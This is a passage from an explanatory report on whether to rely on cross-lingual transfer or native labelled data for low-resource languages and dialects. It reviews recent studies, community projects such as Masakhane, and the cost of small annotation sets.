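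*Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) instead compares how a multilingual model represents the two languages, since even a closely related language is useless if the model cannot process its script. In Ng and colleagues' tests, this method was competitive overall but worse than averaged distances for low-resource target languages. It also needs parallel text, which many of those languages lack.

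### Source languages for large models

XLM-R and mT5 are old models, and similarity between languages seems to matter less in newer ones. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned seven large models on Arabic reading questions, then tested them in three related languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese, Korean and French). The largest GPT-OSS model improved by 44 points in Hebrew, but also by 33 in French. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters already did well before fine-tuning and improved by only one point on average.

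After an adjustment for starting scores, the related languages gained about eight points less than the others. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models had mainly learned the test's format. The same models improved by similar amounts when they reasoned in writing, which supports this conclusion. With only 100 questions per language, the study could have missed a small benefit from relatedness.

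The best worked examples to put in a prompt are often not in the target language. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, tested six small models on seven tasks, with four examples per prompt. The target language was its own best source in only about 24% of cases, though chance alone would give 6% to 14% with 7 to 18 languages to choose from. Similarity between languages did not reliably predict which examples worked.

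Philippy and colleagues also report that low-resource languages such as Telugu were the best sources and English one of the worst. That ranking is doubtful because they averaged each source's results over all the other languages. English's average therefore leaves out English, the easiest target, while Telugu's leaves out one of the hardest. Even if the choice of source made no difference, this calculation would put English near the bottom.

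Training in the target language has a clearer advantage in reinforcement learning. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on computer-generated reasoning problems in one language at a time. On the kinds of problem used in training, accuracy in Swahili rose by 32.2 points after training in Swahili, 20.5 after Telugu and 17.3 after English. Accuracy in French rose by 25.6 points after training in French, 24.6 after Spanish and 21.8 after English. The training language mattered much less on new kinds of problem, where gains in Swahili ranged from 5.4 to 6.6 points across nine training languages, including English. Training some models in certain languages also made them much worse in others, so developers need to test more than the target language.

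The training method also matters. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on English maths solutions often helped little, or even hurt performance, in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, while reinforcement learning helped more often. Developers can also use more than one source language. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) found that training on a more varied mix of languages helped even those outside the mix.

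### Arguments for transfer and for native data

Supporters of transfer point to the work of labelling data in more than 6,000 languages, which Turc and colleagues call "a massive undertaking". A developer can instead fine-tune a multilingual model once and use it in many languages, including ones added later. Ng and colleagues add that measures of the distance between languages exist for thousands of languages and can help developers choose a source language without any text in the target language. Without transfer, a language that will never have a large collection of text may have no system at all.

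Supporters of native data argue that transfer cannot supply what the source data lacks. More than half of the names in MasakhaNER 2.0 come from Africa, and an English dataset would include few of them. Developers also need native data to find out whether transfer worked. Researchers needed labelled Xhosa text, for example, to learn that a model trained on English scored 24.5 on it.

Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026), in *Versteasch du mi?*, want communities to control their own data, and regard whether models should handle a dialect as a mainly political question. Better accuracy would not answer that argument, because speakers might reasonably refuse to have their private conversations collected, even to build a better model.

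### How many native examples are enough?

A few hours of labelling can match transfer from the best source language. In Adelani and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned on 100 sentences in the target language scored below 50 on average, and models fine-tuned on 500 scored above 75. Zero-shot transfer from the best source language scored close to the 500-sentence models in most languages, while transfer from English averaged 56.9. Training on the best source language first and then on the target-language sentences improved the results further.

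Labelling 500 sentences took each annotator about two and a half hours. At the project's rate of $10 an hour, that is $25 per annotator, or $75 for the three who labelled each language. Finding the text, training the annotators and settling disagreements cost extra. The full training sets, with about 3,400 to 7,800 sentences per language, raised the average to 87.3, so 500 sentences are a good start but not a substitute for a full dataset.

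In experiments by Lauscher and colleagues, a few labeled examples in the target language helped with parsing far more than with natural language inference. Such examples seem to help most when the answer depends on word forms or grammar.

### Regional and single-language models

Before the current large models, adapting a general model to a region improved its results. Adelani and colleagues compared XLM-R with AfroXLM-R, a version further trained on 17 African languages and three other languages. When fine-tuned on native labels, the large version of XLM-R scored 85.1 and the large version of AfroXLM-R scored 87.0. AfriBERTa, trained only on African languages, averaged 83.0, but its published scores match multilingual BERT's exactly in 16 of the 20 languages. This is probably a copying error, so the comparison with AfriBERTa is unreliable.

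Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. Sainz and colleagues' largest Basque model came close to GPT-4o, while GPT-5 beat the specialised models on Setswana sentiment analysis. In the tests of borrowed wording, Swallow outperformed the large general models in Japanese, but Sabiá had no clear advantage in Portuguese.

Large general models tend to be more accurate, but a specialised model can come close and may write more naturally. It can also be much cheaper, as Sarvam's models are for Indian languages, and an organisation can run an open specialised model on its own computers. The models compared here differ greatly in size, so these comparisons do not show how much specialisation itself contributes.

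### Community projects and what they have delivered

Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, has produced some of the best evidence in this debate. Its members led work on the MasakhaNER 2.0 dataset and released the data, code and models. Calling the dataset "native" can be misleading, because for 11 of the 20 languages the team could not find enough original text and used news translated from English or French. A final check of doubtful labels was also voluntary, and only half of the language teams completed it.

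Masakhane also joined the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a 2026 commitment with dozens of other partners, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, AI4Bharat and UNICEF. It aims to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages AI serves poorly to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. In the first year, the partners plan to speed up work on open data, honest measurement, usable tools, and protections for privacy and consent.

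The commitment includes a promise to report progress, but no results yet. It has no budget, list of languages or targets for individual partners, and it does not define how well a tool must work to count. Its aims of open licensing and data sovereignty may also conflict, because an open licence usually lets anybody use the data, while data sovereignty means that a community can decide who uses it and for what. Partners will have to settle this before they collect recordings, because a community cannot easily withdraw data that others have already copied.

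Releasing a dataset also does not show that speakers benefit. *Beyond Good Intentions* (Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla, 2026) examined the abstracts and introductions of 100 papers on multilingual and low-resource NLP, and found that 55% gave serving communities as a goal and 48% gave reducing inequality. In 42%, such claims often had weak support, such as anecdotes, warnings of a threat or the authors' own earlier papers. The paper includes a mock introduction about a benchmark that would rescue English from digital exclusion, to show how odd such claims can sound.

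The percentages may not hold for the whole field, because the team searched partly for words such as "revival" and "decolonization", which would turn up papers with large ambitions. But their main point does not depend on the exact figures. A benchmark does not necessarily help save an endangered language, and a researcher who is a native speaker does not necessarily know what the whole community needs. A project that claims to help farmers or patients should ask them what they need and later check whether they use the result.

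### Dialects without a standard form

Collecting native data is harder when speakers do not share a standard way of writing. Platzgummer and colleagues discuss Kurdish, which has over 40 million speakers in several countries, and the German dialects of South Tyrol in Italy, which about 300,000 people use every day. Their title is dialect for "Do you understand me?", which in standard German is "Verstehst du mich?" A tokenizer trained on standard German may split the dialect word "Versteasch" into fragments, and another writer may spell it differently.

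Many language resources identify languages by international three-letter codes, which can hide a dialect entirely. Bavarian has a code, but resources often file South Tyrolean under a broader label, making it difficult to find out whether a model's training data included the dialect or how well the model performs on it. A good score for "German" or "Kurdish" may therefore apply only to the standard or best-documented variety.

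Transfer from the standard language can help with a dialect. Platzgummer and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Aepli and Sennrich that adds random spelling changes to the training text so that a model depends less on exact spellings. These changes will not teach the model the dialect's own words or grammar, so it also needs text from speakers, preferably with their different spellings left as written. If developers corrected the spellings to one form, they would create a standard that speakers had not chosen.

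### Which choice to make

English is a reasonable source when a strong model already handles the target language well and the task depends mostly on general reasoning. It is a poor default for recognising names or analysing grammar in a low-resource language, especially with smaller models. There, developers should test both English and a closely related language that has labelled data. If they have earlier results for the same task in other languages, a ranker trained on those results is the best-supported way to choose a source language. Otherwise, averaging several measures of distance between languages is safer than relying on one, such as family or geography.

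If speakers are willing to help, a developer should have them label a test set first, because every other choice depends on knowing what works. Another few hundred labelled sentences are worth collecting when the task involves names or grammar. A larger native dataset makes sense when the content is local, such as insults about caste, or when the model barely knows the language or dialect. Where nobody can collect that much, transfer is still the practical choice, but speakers should check the output before anyone relies on it.
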